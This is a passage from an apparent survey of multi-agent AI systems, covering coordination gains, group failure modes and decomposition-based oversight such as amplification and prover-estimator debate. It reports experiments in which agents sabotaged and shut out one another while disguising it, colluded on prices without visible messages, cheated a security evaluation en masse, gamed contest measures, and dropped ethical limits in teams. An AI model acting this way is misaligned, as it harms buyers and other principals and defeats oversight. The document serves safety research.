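The nine studies are not a random sample. Six were designed as skeptical audits, and one supplied 180 of the 516 combinations. Most concern debate and similar methods on short questions. Dividing the work helps little there, because a short question fits easily into one context, every agent sees the same evidence, and there is no long series of jobs to run in parallel. From Kim and colleagues' experiments, the audit includes only software repair and command-line tasks, where teams tended to lose, and omits financial analysis, where teams did best. The audit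 is therefore good evidence against using debate to answer exam questions, but weak evidence about a week-long research project.

Some of the positive results in the audit also have other explanations. For example, the expert-designed division that helped GPT-5 so much with price tables used different tools from the single agent's.

### Evidence from longer work

Anthropic tested cooperation on a job that takes many hours, finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave 45 agents the same instructions, their own virtual computers, and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The 45 agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about 10 flaws per million tokens,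 compared with about 3 for the independent agents.

But the independent agents were told to look only in each project's core code, and about half of the team's flaws were elsewhere. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to look where flaws were easy to find. Testing a third group of agents with the team's freedom but no forum would show how much communication added.

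Agents working without a forum might waste a lot of effort, because agents running on one model tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. The 45 agents that shared a forum built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Without it, many of them might have searched the same files for the same flaws. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, and the independent agents found 9 that the team missed, so a company that wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both.

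The difference between teams and independent agents is larger in mathematics. Of the 23 research-level problems that Lattimer and colleagues used, independent agents solved 8 (35%), the team of four solved 13 (57%), and the organization working in phases solved 18 (78%). These scores alone don't show how much of the gain comes from coordination, because the phased organization will use more computation than a simpler system unless something limits it. If the independent agents could have solved 18 problems with the same number of tokens as the phased organization, the coordination gain would be zero. Still, the result suggests that cooperation can help models abandon unproductive lines of reasoning, which longer thinking may not do.

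In another experiment, Lattimer and colleagues kept the number of agents fixed. The same ten agents worked on a set of tasks called ProgramLab, either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task, and choosing it raised scores by up to 13 points. The number of agents cannot explain this difference, although one structure could still have used more tokens per agent.

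Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring how much coordination adds when work is divided, using financial tasks with matched budgets. Independent agents achieved about 70% of the improvement that teams with a coordinator did, so most of the improvement was possible without communication between agents.

### The practical case for a single agent

Developers also have to build and maintain these systems, and some have concluded that teams of agents are not worth the trouble. Drawing on experience with OpenHands, an open-source framework for programming agents, Neubig recommends a single agent with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. Neubig contrasts this with a system that has separate agents to plan, reproduce a bug, locate it, edit the code and verify the repair. The verifier can't search the code to check its verdict, because only the locating agent has the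 search tools. A summary of where the bug is may also omit details that the editor needs, and developers have five sets of instructions to maintain.

Neubig admits that giving one agent every instruction costs more and can distract it. A newer technique reduces that problem by letting the agent load instructions and tools only when it needs them. According to Anthropic, letting a model search for tools can cut token use by up to 85% and makes it better at choosing the right one. Anthropic also describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked as well.

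Anthropic's October 2026 advice to merge subagents into the main agent draws on similar experience. The company had often seen designs in which a classifier sorts requests, a fixed series of steps processes them, and a coordinator manages specialists on top. Feedback was often that the model no longer needed most of this structure, and that one clear set of instructions, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most uses. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports that one customer measured roughly twice the speed after such a change.

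Some of the trouble came from how the companies organized the work. Each department had built its own subagent, so the work was split by department. KIberblick notes that each department then tested only its own part and nobody measured the overall result. Department boundaries have little to do with which information belongs together, so these failures are not evidence against dividing a wide search into independent parts.

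Anthropic makes exceptions to its advice, including when one agent struggles to choose between its tools or has conflicting instructions. OpenHands' own blog later published an argument for using teams. Geng (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, argues that single agents struggle with accuracy and time on jobs such as building a software library from scratch or reproducing a research paper. Geng's system gives each agent a separate copy of the code and uses tests and a controlled merging process to combine their work.

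### What better models change

Better models raise the score of a single agent, which leaves a team less room to improve on it. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams tended to stop helping once one agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Tran and Kiela compared several generations of Gemini with no limit on thinking tokens. Newer models improved both the single agent and the sequential team, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. Larger context windows and better ways of summarizing old material remove another reason to divide the work.

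But better models are also better at cooperating. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a computer game together. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes, but these often conflicted, and the agents abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly touching each other's files. Sonnet 5 was the first model tested that could work on shared files and still get most of its changes accepted. All the games were poor despite the improvement in coordination. In the search for security flaws, however, the same kind of team found 41 flaws with Opus 4.8 and 266 with Mythos Preview.

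The largest team so far described in detail worked on mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using general tools and a shared database. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step, so an agent can rely on another's result without reading the proof behind it. The experiment shows that current models can work productively in very large groups on such a task, but it does not measure how much the coordination itself contributed.

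A given structure can also require less extra computation when the model is stronger. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a manager and an auditor to the agent that does the work. On 17 game tasks, this raised token use for Qwen 3.7-Plus from 10.7 million to 34.3 million per task, but lowered it for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7.

As models improve, a team becomes less necessary for jobs that fit comfortably in one context, while a large team becomes more practical for jobs that would take one agent weeks or require more reading than any context can hold. The boundary between these two kinds of job moves with each generation of models, so a fixed team structure is a poor long-term choice.

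Some newer systems therefore decide during the run whether to divide the work at all. The system in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) works like a single agent on simple tasks and adds other agents only when the goal requires it. In comparisons on command-line tasks that both systems solved, it typically used about 50,000 tokens, while other multi-agent systems used 105,000 to 170,000. This flexibility can make a team slower. In *RoboTeam*, a team with a permanent coordinator was 1.3 times as fast as one that delegated only when there was work to share, but it used 1.9 times as many tokens and exchanged a median of 471 messages per task, compared with 184.

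## Failures of the group that no single agent shows

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that a model's good behavior on its own does not show that a group of its copies will be safe and reliable. The paper describes the opposite view as the prevailing assumption in AI safety research.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input while the pair is unsafe. Suppose one agent writes programs but cannot run them, and another runs only the programs that other agents send it. Neither can do any damage alone, but together they can write and run a harmful program.

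The proof does not show how often real groups fail this way. In practice, we can infer that a group is safe from the safety of its members only if three things are true: the agents' errors are independent, so that one agent catches what another misses; important information reaches the agents that need it; and the agents' goals are compatible. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments testing all three with groups of Claude agents.

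### Copies make the same choices

Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to do the same thing even when they have many options, whereas different people in the same situation often do different things. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs also called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

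Identical choices do more harm when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A tester might not notice this behavior in a single agent, because the system fails only when all the agents do it.

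Similar choices also make extra agents less useful as a safeguard. Let N be the number of agents and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The group is then worth about

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ at 0.7, ten agents are worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4. However many agents join, the figure never rises above 1/ρ, which is 1.43.

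*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, that bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. Markets of 5 to 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent. The agents could see the market price, but copying each other's bets doesn't explain the result, because copies that answered separately still had an average correlation of 0.68 across four models. The choice of questions may have raised both correlations, since models often learn the same misconceptions from the same texts.

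Using different models helps somewhat. The correlation between them was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Some of the similarity comes from training on people's preferences between answers, a common way to make models helpful and well behaved. In one open model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more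 often than by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which also affects models that judge the work of other models.

### Facts that only one agent has

The second premise is that important information reaches the agents that need it. Psychologists have studied this in human groups since 1985 with a test called a hidden profile. In this test, the facts everyone knows favor a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts its members hold separately. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, a choice between four candidates, was a hidden profile.

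People often fail such tests. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of many studies, which found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew.

Anthropic also tested groups of agents that discussed two job candidates and then voted, over 400 episodes per model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did well, but groups running the other models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts could make the right choice, but the facts that all group members had in common favored the wrong candidate.

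Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found a similar gap across 15 models from four developers. On 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. They also tested people on three of these tasks. After discussion, human groups scored 38.5% and groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 23.3%. With all the facts, people scored 60.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 73.3%. GPT-4.1 therefore reasoned better than people from complete information but was worse at pooling information split among a group.

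To find the cause, Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could combine the facts once they had them all, but had not shared them on their own. On the three tasks that people also tried, instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their score only to 46.7%.

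A short procedure worked much better than that instruction. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80%. Adding one agent told to disagree was less reliable. It roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score on one set of tasks, to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

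Although larger groups have more information to pool, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The gain shrank unevenly as groups grew, and there were only five tasks for groups of seven.

Complete disclosure is harder in the twenty-company search than in these tests, where each agent had only a few private facts. If five subagents each read 40,000 tokens of filings and reported everything, they would fill the coordinator's context again, so the coordinator has to know what to ask for.

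### When discussion makes a group worse

Agents that share information must also decide whom to believe. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted informants. One informant lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could detect the lies by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

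Making agents generally more skeptical would help on this test but could hurt on hidden-profile tasks, where the group must listen to the one member who has a fact the others don't know. Anthropic points out that people rely on reputation, courts and peer review to decide when to trust someone, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

Discussion can lower accuracy even when nobody lies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the point at which this happens. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. After the round, the expected share of right agents is

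p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Subtracting p gives the change, a(1 − p) − bp. This is negative when p is greater than a/(a + b).

Suppose discussion corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones. Discussion then lowers accuracy in any group that starts above a threshold of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. In a group that starts at 80%, 6% of all the agents become right (0.2 × 0.3) and 8% become wrong (0.8 × 0.1), so accuracy falls to 78%. It falls because the group has four times as many right agents as wrong ones, while discussion is only three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one.

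An outside check can raise the threshold. If a program blocks three out of four changes from right to wrong and lets every correction through, b falls to 2.5% and the threshold rises to about 92%. The group that started at 80% then improves to 84%.

The derivation treats a and b as constant, but in real groups they depend on the other agents' answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o agents four other agents' answers to exam questions. The agents' accuracy after discussion was 14% when one of the four answers was right, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. A group that is mostly right about a question therefore loses less accuracy than the simple model predicts, and most of the loss occurs on questions where the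 majority starts out wrong.

Agents also change their answers without influence from others. On questions where the agents disagreed, 37% of answers changed when Hao and colleagues asked the agents to reconsider on their own. Some changes that look like conformity in a debate are therefore ordinary instability. Individual agents were more accurate after reading each other's reasoning (45.9%) than after reconsidering alone (42.2%). But across all the questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time either way, and the discussion used 57% more tokens.

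For a human overseer, the more serious effect is that discussion makes agreement less informative. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's exam test, five debating agents agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that after debating mathematics problems, thirty copies of a small model gave answers about as varied as those of two independent agents. When the copies revised their answers alone, the answers were about as varied as those of six. Less variety is no loss if the agents converge on the right answer, but an overseer can't tell from the agreement alone whether they have.

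Telling agents to care more about accuracy may not help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), promising them a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned.

### Agents with conflicting goals

To test the third premise, Anthropic had three copies of one model each translate the same piece of software into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model.

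With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some disguised what they were doing. Many runs ended when one agent shut out the rest, and in other runs all but one agent gave up. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, removed their harmful programs and asked for a person to step in.

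Mythos-class agents often shut the others out before agreeing to a truce, so a truce at the end does not mean that the agents behaved well throughout. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest over which programming language made the software run best, and the losers abandoned their own instructions. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor its language. In a company, two of the three people who had given instructions would not get what they asked for, and none of the three would have decided which language won.

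Such conflicts are more likely when the agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can make the whole group perform worse, and noted that there may be no team leader to settle disputes. Anthropic's three agents were an extreme case because their instructions were incompatible. A coordinator that writes every subagent's instructions can avoid many of these conflicts, but it may also create some by assigning the same file to two subagents.

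Agents with competing goals can also cooperate in ways that harm others. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, where they all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings, so an overseer who looked for messages between them would find none. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, but buyers would pay more.

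Developers also cannot assume that separate agents will stay separate. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work separately on a security evaluation organized themselves and cooperated for days to cheat on it, as Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Constraints lost when the work is divided

A group can also behave badly when all its agents share one goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution was unethical. Ten were consulting jobs modeled on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies, and two were software projects. In one software project, the agents built a news recommender to maximize views, using data in which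 false stories tended to get more views.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the business goal better than single agents but followed Claude's published principles less closely. Human raters scored the ethics of the teams' consulting proposals at 0.38 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents also refused more often, but this accounted for only about 22% of the gap in the automated ethics scores.

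Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the division of work. A single agent had the whole problem in its context and always considered the ethics of a consulting job. In a team, agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, contributed to the proposal without considering its ethics. Some agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but their teammates ignored them and then left them out of later messages. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Nobody had written the ethical limits into the subtasks, so they were lost in the same way as the purchase of company 15.

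With a newer model, Opus 4.5, teams scored nearly as high on ethics as single agents on some tasks. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a project on treating hospital patients. In the news project, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

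*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that no study of this kind establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Opus 4.1 may have had weaknesses that working in a team merely exposed. The experiments still show that a developer cannot predict a team's behavior from the model's behavior alone.

### Better models, uneven progress

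Newer models did better on most of Anthropic's group tests, but improvement on one measure did not guarantee improvement on another. In the computer-game experiment, the share of changes accepted fell as the groups grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 and less so for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Agents running the two newer models mostly kept to their own files, so the acceptance share alone would have wrongly suggested that they had learned to work together.

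Instructions about how to organize made little difference. Anthropic tried letting the agents form their own teams, telling them which kinds of team to form, and putting one agent in charge as chief executive.

Mythos 5 was the best model at pooling facts and ending conflicts, yet its agents sometimes used force before they made peace. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't come automatically from greater intelligence or from good behavior by individual agents. Developers therefore have to test the group they plan to use. This is feasible for a fixed team, which they can treat as one large agent, but much harder when a coordinator creates its subagents during the run, because it may assemble a group nobody has tested.

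## Decomposition as a way to check work that people cannot check whole

Dividing a task can hide an ethical limit from every agent working on it, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. It can also produce pieces small enough for a person to judge. Researchers proposed this use of division years before language models could search the web or write a large program. Their argument is still one of the main reasons to hope that people can oversee work they could not do themselves.

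### A person with many copies of a model

Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into small ones, each of which someone can answer without knowing the rest. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. People can train a model by demonstrating a task or judging the model's attempts, but both methods fail when the task is too complicated for a person to evaluate. Rewarding something easier to measure instead can teach the model the wrong behavior. Iterated amplification builds the training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier ones.

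*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version, Amp(M), as a procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate these answers, then repeat the process with the improved model.

Suppose the person always splits a question into five. At first M can handle only simple questions, such as finding the research spending in one company's annual report, and the person combines five such answers into one. M is then trained to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person asks M five questions of this larger kind, so the result depends on 25 simple answers. After six rounds it depends on 5⁶, or 15,625, though the person never combines more than five answers at once.

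Each round can also copy mistakes from the one before. If the model learns to count an acquired company twice, the person gets that error back inside a finished answer, where it is harder to see. The 2020 overview therefore pairs the method with inspections, in which the person and the model examine the model together each time training changes it.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on algorithmic problems, which have exact rules, and found that it could learn complex behavior efficiently. The full cycle never became a standard way to train language models. In 2021 OpenAI used a simplified version to summarize books. A model summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, until it had summarized the whole book, so a person could judge each summary by reading only the text that went into it. Christiano left OpenAI that year and turned to other problems. Ought,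 a nonprofit that had tested factored cognition with human participants, moved on to build Elicit, an AI research assistant.

Researchers have kept more of the structure than of the training method. Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents also answer questions by consulting copies of themselves, but a program or another model scores their work. Christiano and colleagues used no outside reward, because the person at the top of the tree supplied the judgment.

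### The case for checking in parts

An analysis might have 1,000 steps and be more than any one person could have written. If a person can judge any single step from a page of background, a hundred people can check ten steps each, and none of them needs to be as capable as the agents that did the work. They can trace a bad step to the agent responsible. Once a model has learned from them how to check well, it can take over the routine checks, so the amount of checking can grow with the amount of work.

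This works only if three assumptions hold, all of them open to doubt: hard questions divide into parts that a person can judge, sound parts make a sound whole, and the system actually reaches its answer through the parts it shows.

### Insight that resists division

Some answers depend on seeing the whole at once. Someone who summarizes one chapter of a detective novel cannot tell which detail will matter twenty chapters later. OpenAI's book summaries often read like lists of events, and only about one in twenty was as good as a person's.

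Ought's experiments with people had mixed results too. In 2020 it reported a test in which each participant judged a single step of an argument about a film review. Together the participants exposed some of the bad arguments by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a given step was valid, even in arguments with only a few steps. This is especially a problem for oversight, because small steps are supposed to be easy to judge.

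More recent tests with language models mostly measure whether dividing a problem helps agents find answers. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues' agents made over a million correct moves, but they followed a procedure people had supplied. The record of a divided mathematical project is a better place to look for insight. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

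On the tenth day, one agent took over a step that another had expected to take weeks and finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes. It had noticed that a proof it wrote that Friday already contained the hardest part in a different form. On the fourth day, an agent was checking a lemma (a smaller result on the way to the main one) that a colleague had estimated at a few days' work. It found that the proof had a hidden dependence on one of the deepest theorems in the project, which the agents expected to take months. Both discoveries depended on knowing about distant parts of the work. A subagent with a fresh context and one small question would probably have missed them.

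The best reply is that oversight only requires people to divide the checking, not the discovery. Anthropic's announcement *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts how Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the review, a mathematician's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year trying to close it and had nearly given up when he realized that an approach he had discarded earlier would work. Nobody could have assigned that realization as a subtask, but once Wiles had written it down, other mathematicians could check it line by line.

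This reply is convincing for mathematics, where a finished proof has to contain every reason for its conclusion. It is weaker for a judgment such as whether the other side in a negotiation is bluffing, because an experienced negotiator may be right without being able to list steps for anyone to check.

### One false step in a thousand

The combined result can be wrong even when every part is correct, as the purchase of company 15 showed. Someone therefore has to check how the parts combine, and that check may need more context than any of the parts did.

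A more serious problem, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, can arise even when the parts would combine correctly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) studies it in debates between two AI systems, where one divides a question into subproblems and proposes an answer to each, and the other chooses a subproblem to dispute. The first debater may be able to divide a false argument so that only one answer is wrong and neither debater can feasibly work out which.

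If one of 1,000 steps is false, a person who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. People would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. Random checks are much more effective on careless work. If 50 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, checking 50 at random would expose at least one error about 93% of the time.

The paper's example, credited there to Barnes, is testing whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims that no range contains a divisor. Exactly one of those claims about the ranges is false. The honest opponent can use a quick standard test to show that the number is not prime, and so knows that one range contains a divisor. But identifying that range would be a large step toward factoring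 the number, which is infeasible if the number is big enough. An opponent that has to pick one range to dispute will lose 999 times out of 1,000, despite being right that the number is not prime.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover divides the problem, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The estimator no longer has to find the false claim. Here it can give every range a 0.1% chance of containing a divisor. Over 1,000 ranges, these chances add up to one expected divisor, which is enough to reject the claim that there are none.

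The prover may then dispute one of the estimates, and the debate continues on that part, with rewards in every round. But a prover that does not know where the divisor is has no way to pick a badly wrong estimate. It could try to obfuscate again by dividing the disputed part in the same way. According to the paper, the estimator's probability would then be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts, or one in a million with 1,000 parts.

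The protocol's guarantee assumes stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. If every estimate could be off by 0.1%, a sound argument with 1,000 necessary steps might look as doubtful as an obfuscated one. An argument resting on twenty independent pieces of evidence, any twelve of which would be enough, would easily withstand such errors. The honest debater therefore needs a stable argument for the truth, and some true claims may not have one.

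The guarantee also requires correct judgments on the smallest questions at the end of the debate, which Ought's participants could not always provide. The proof covers what an honest debater could achieve with about as much computation as its opponent, but it cannot establish whether training would produce such a debater.

### Whether the answer comes from the displayed steps

Checking an argument reveals little about a system that did not use that argument to reach its answer. Suppose a coordinator learned from its training data which company raised its research spending most. It could name that company and attach five subagents' reports that had no influence on its choice. A person who found the reports sound would trust the coordinator's method for the wrong reason, and the coordinator might fail next year, when that training data is out of date.

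Training can encourage this. Under outcome supervision, the reward depends only on the final result, so a model gets the same reward for a right answer whether it followed its written steps or guessed and wrote the steps to fit. Under process supervision, a person or a model judges each step, so bad reasoning lowers the reward even when the final answer is right.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding only final answers with giving feedback on each step in school mathematics problems. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers and needed less labeling. But getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps, or a model trained to imitate that feedback. Among solutions with right answers, their best system cut the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in earlier work. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one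 model to grade individual steps and another to grade whole solutions by their final answers. When each chose among many attempts at harder problems, the step grader picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the whole-solution grader 72.4%.

Step supervision takes a lot of human labor, however. Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000 human labels, all for mathematics problems with short solutions. Rewarding steps that look right to a judge may also teach a model to write convincing steps instead of useful ones. Developers have since relied heavily on rewards for final results, which a program can often check easily. By the end of Kimi K2.5's coordinator training, for example, the reward depended only on the final result.

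Gandhi and colleagues use a separate verdict on each subtask, which is a compromise because nobody grades the steps inside a subtask. These verdicts could catch invented figures, but they would not show whether the coordinator used the figures it received.

An overseer can test whether a coordinator's table came from a subagent's report by changing the report. If the overseer makes the figure for company 7 ten times as large and the table stays the same, the table may not have come from that report, or the coordinator may have correctly recognized the figure as absurd and ignored it. A smaller change would be more informative because the coordinator would have less reason to reject it. The test takes little compute when a run is short.

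### Formal proof as a test case

Formal mathematics avoids much of this trouble. Mathematicians write their definitions, statements and proofs in a language such as Lean, and Lean's kernel, a relatively small program, checks every step. The check is the same whether the agent found the proof by insight, by trial and error or by copying another agent. The kernel also catches the false step in an obfuscated argument, because it does not have to choose which of the 1,000 steps to check.

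A team led from Tsinghua University has been formalizing parts of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long proof about the basic building blocks of symmetry. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the project's longest chain of dependent results had 458 levels by August. If human review left each level with a 99.9% chance of being sound, the whole chain would have only a 63% chance of being sound.

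Anthropic's early attempts at the Fermat project failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes the platform as breaking large theorems into small proof obligations for people and agents to tackle in parallel. The platform keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on. Any agent can split a statement further, and the others can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on.

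Over 11 days, the agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean and proved the 29,511 theorems used in the final proof. One researcher directed them lightly, and Anthropic quotes instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

Before working on a statement, the agents usually had others check that it was true as written, but these reviews sometimes missed errors. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma because it had argued about a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found the counterexample. That evening, an agent admitted that it had approved a different false lemma because it had canceled a term on the wrong side of an equation. According to the agents' record, Claude had made and corrected the same kind of mistake in its own work less than three hours earlier.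 Copies of one model probably share such weaknesses.

In an ordinary research report, a false claim that survives review ends up in the conclusion. Here the agents' judgment affected only how fast the work went. A false claim could waste time, but Lean's kernel would not accept a proof of it.

### From proved parts to a proved theorem

At 10:01 p.m. on August 17, Prove2Me marked the final theorem as proved, but the proof as a whole still needed checking. The platform had checked each theorem separately, assuming that any statements the theorem relied on were true. If theorems A and B had relied on each other, both could have passed without either being proved. A proof might also have used an extra assumption or established something slightly different from the theorem's statement.

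The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later, it built them as a single Lean project, with the build set to fail if the final theorem used anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms or if any proof contained a placeholder for an unproved step. Two outside programs then checked the released files. One confirmed that the final statement exactly matched a reference version and ran the entire proof through the kernel again. The other, an independent version of the kernel written in a different programming language, accepted every declaration.

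Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem, also compiled the proof and ran the comparison program. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post from a project that teaches mathematicians Lean, he reports that it "checks out". He adds that the new argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier formalization by other mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes, so together they leave no gap. Checking for such gaps is also a composition check, and Lean does it automatically when the final statement covers every n above 2.

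In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished an even larger project, formalizing the whole classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the agents divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

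Checking the parts this closely exposed problems people had missed. Most were minor, such as typographical errors and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof. The most serious problem was a false step in Walter's 1986 argument for one of the main supporting theorems. 虎嗅网 names a specific group as the counterexample. Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon, two experts on the classification, on a different argument, which required a new theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish the list of errors along with the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

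These projects are strong evidence that dividing work can make it checkable on a scale no person could manage. But they had a kernel that checks every step and a build that checks how the steps combine. A table of research spending has no comparable checks, so a person would still have to notice the purchase of company 15.

### What people still have to check

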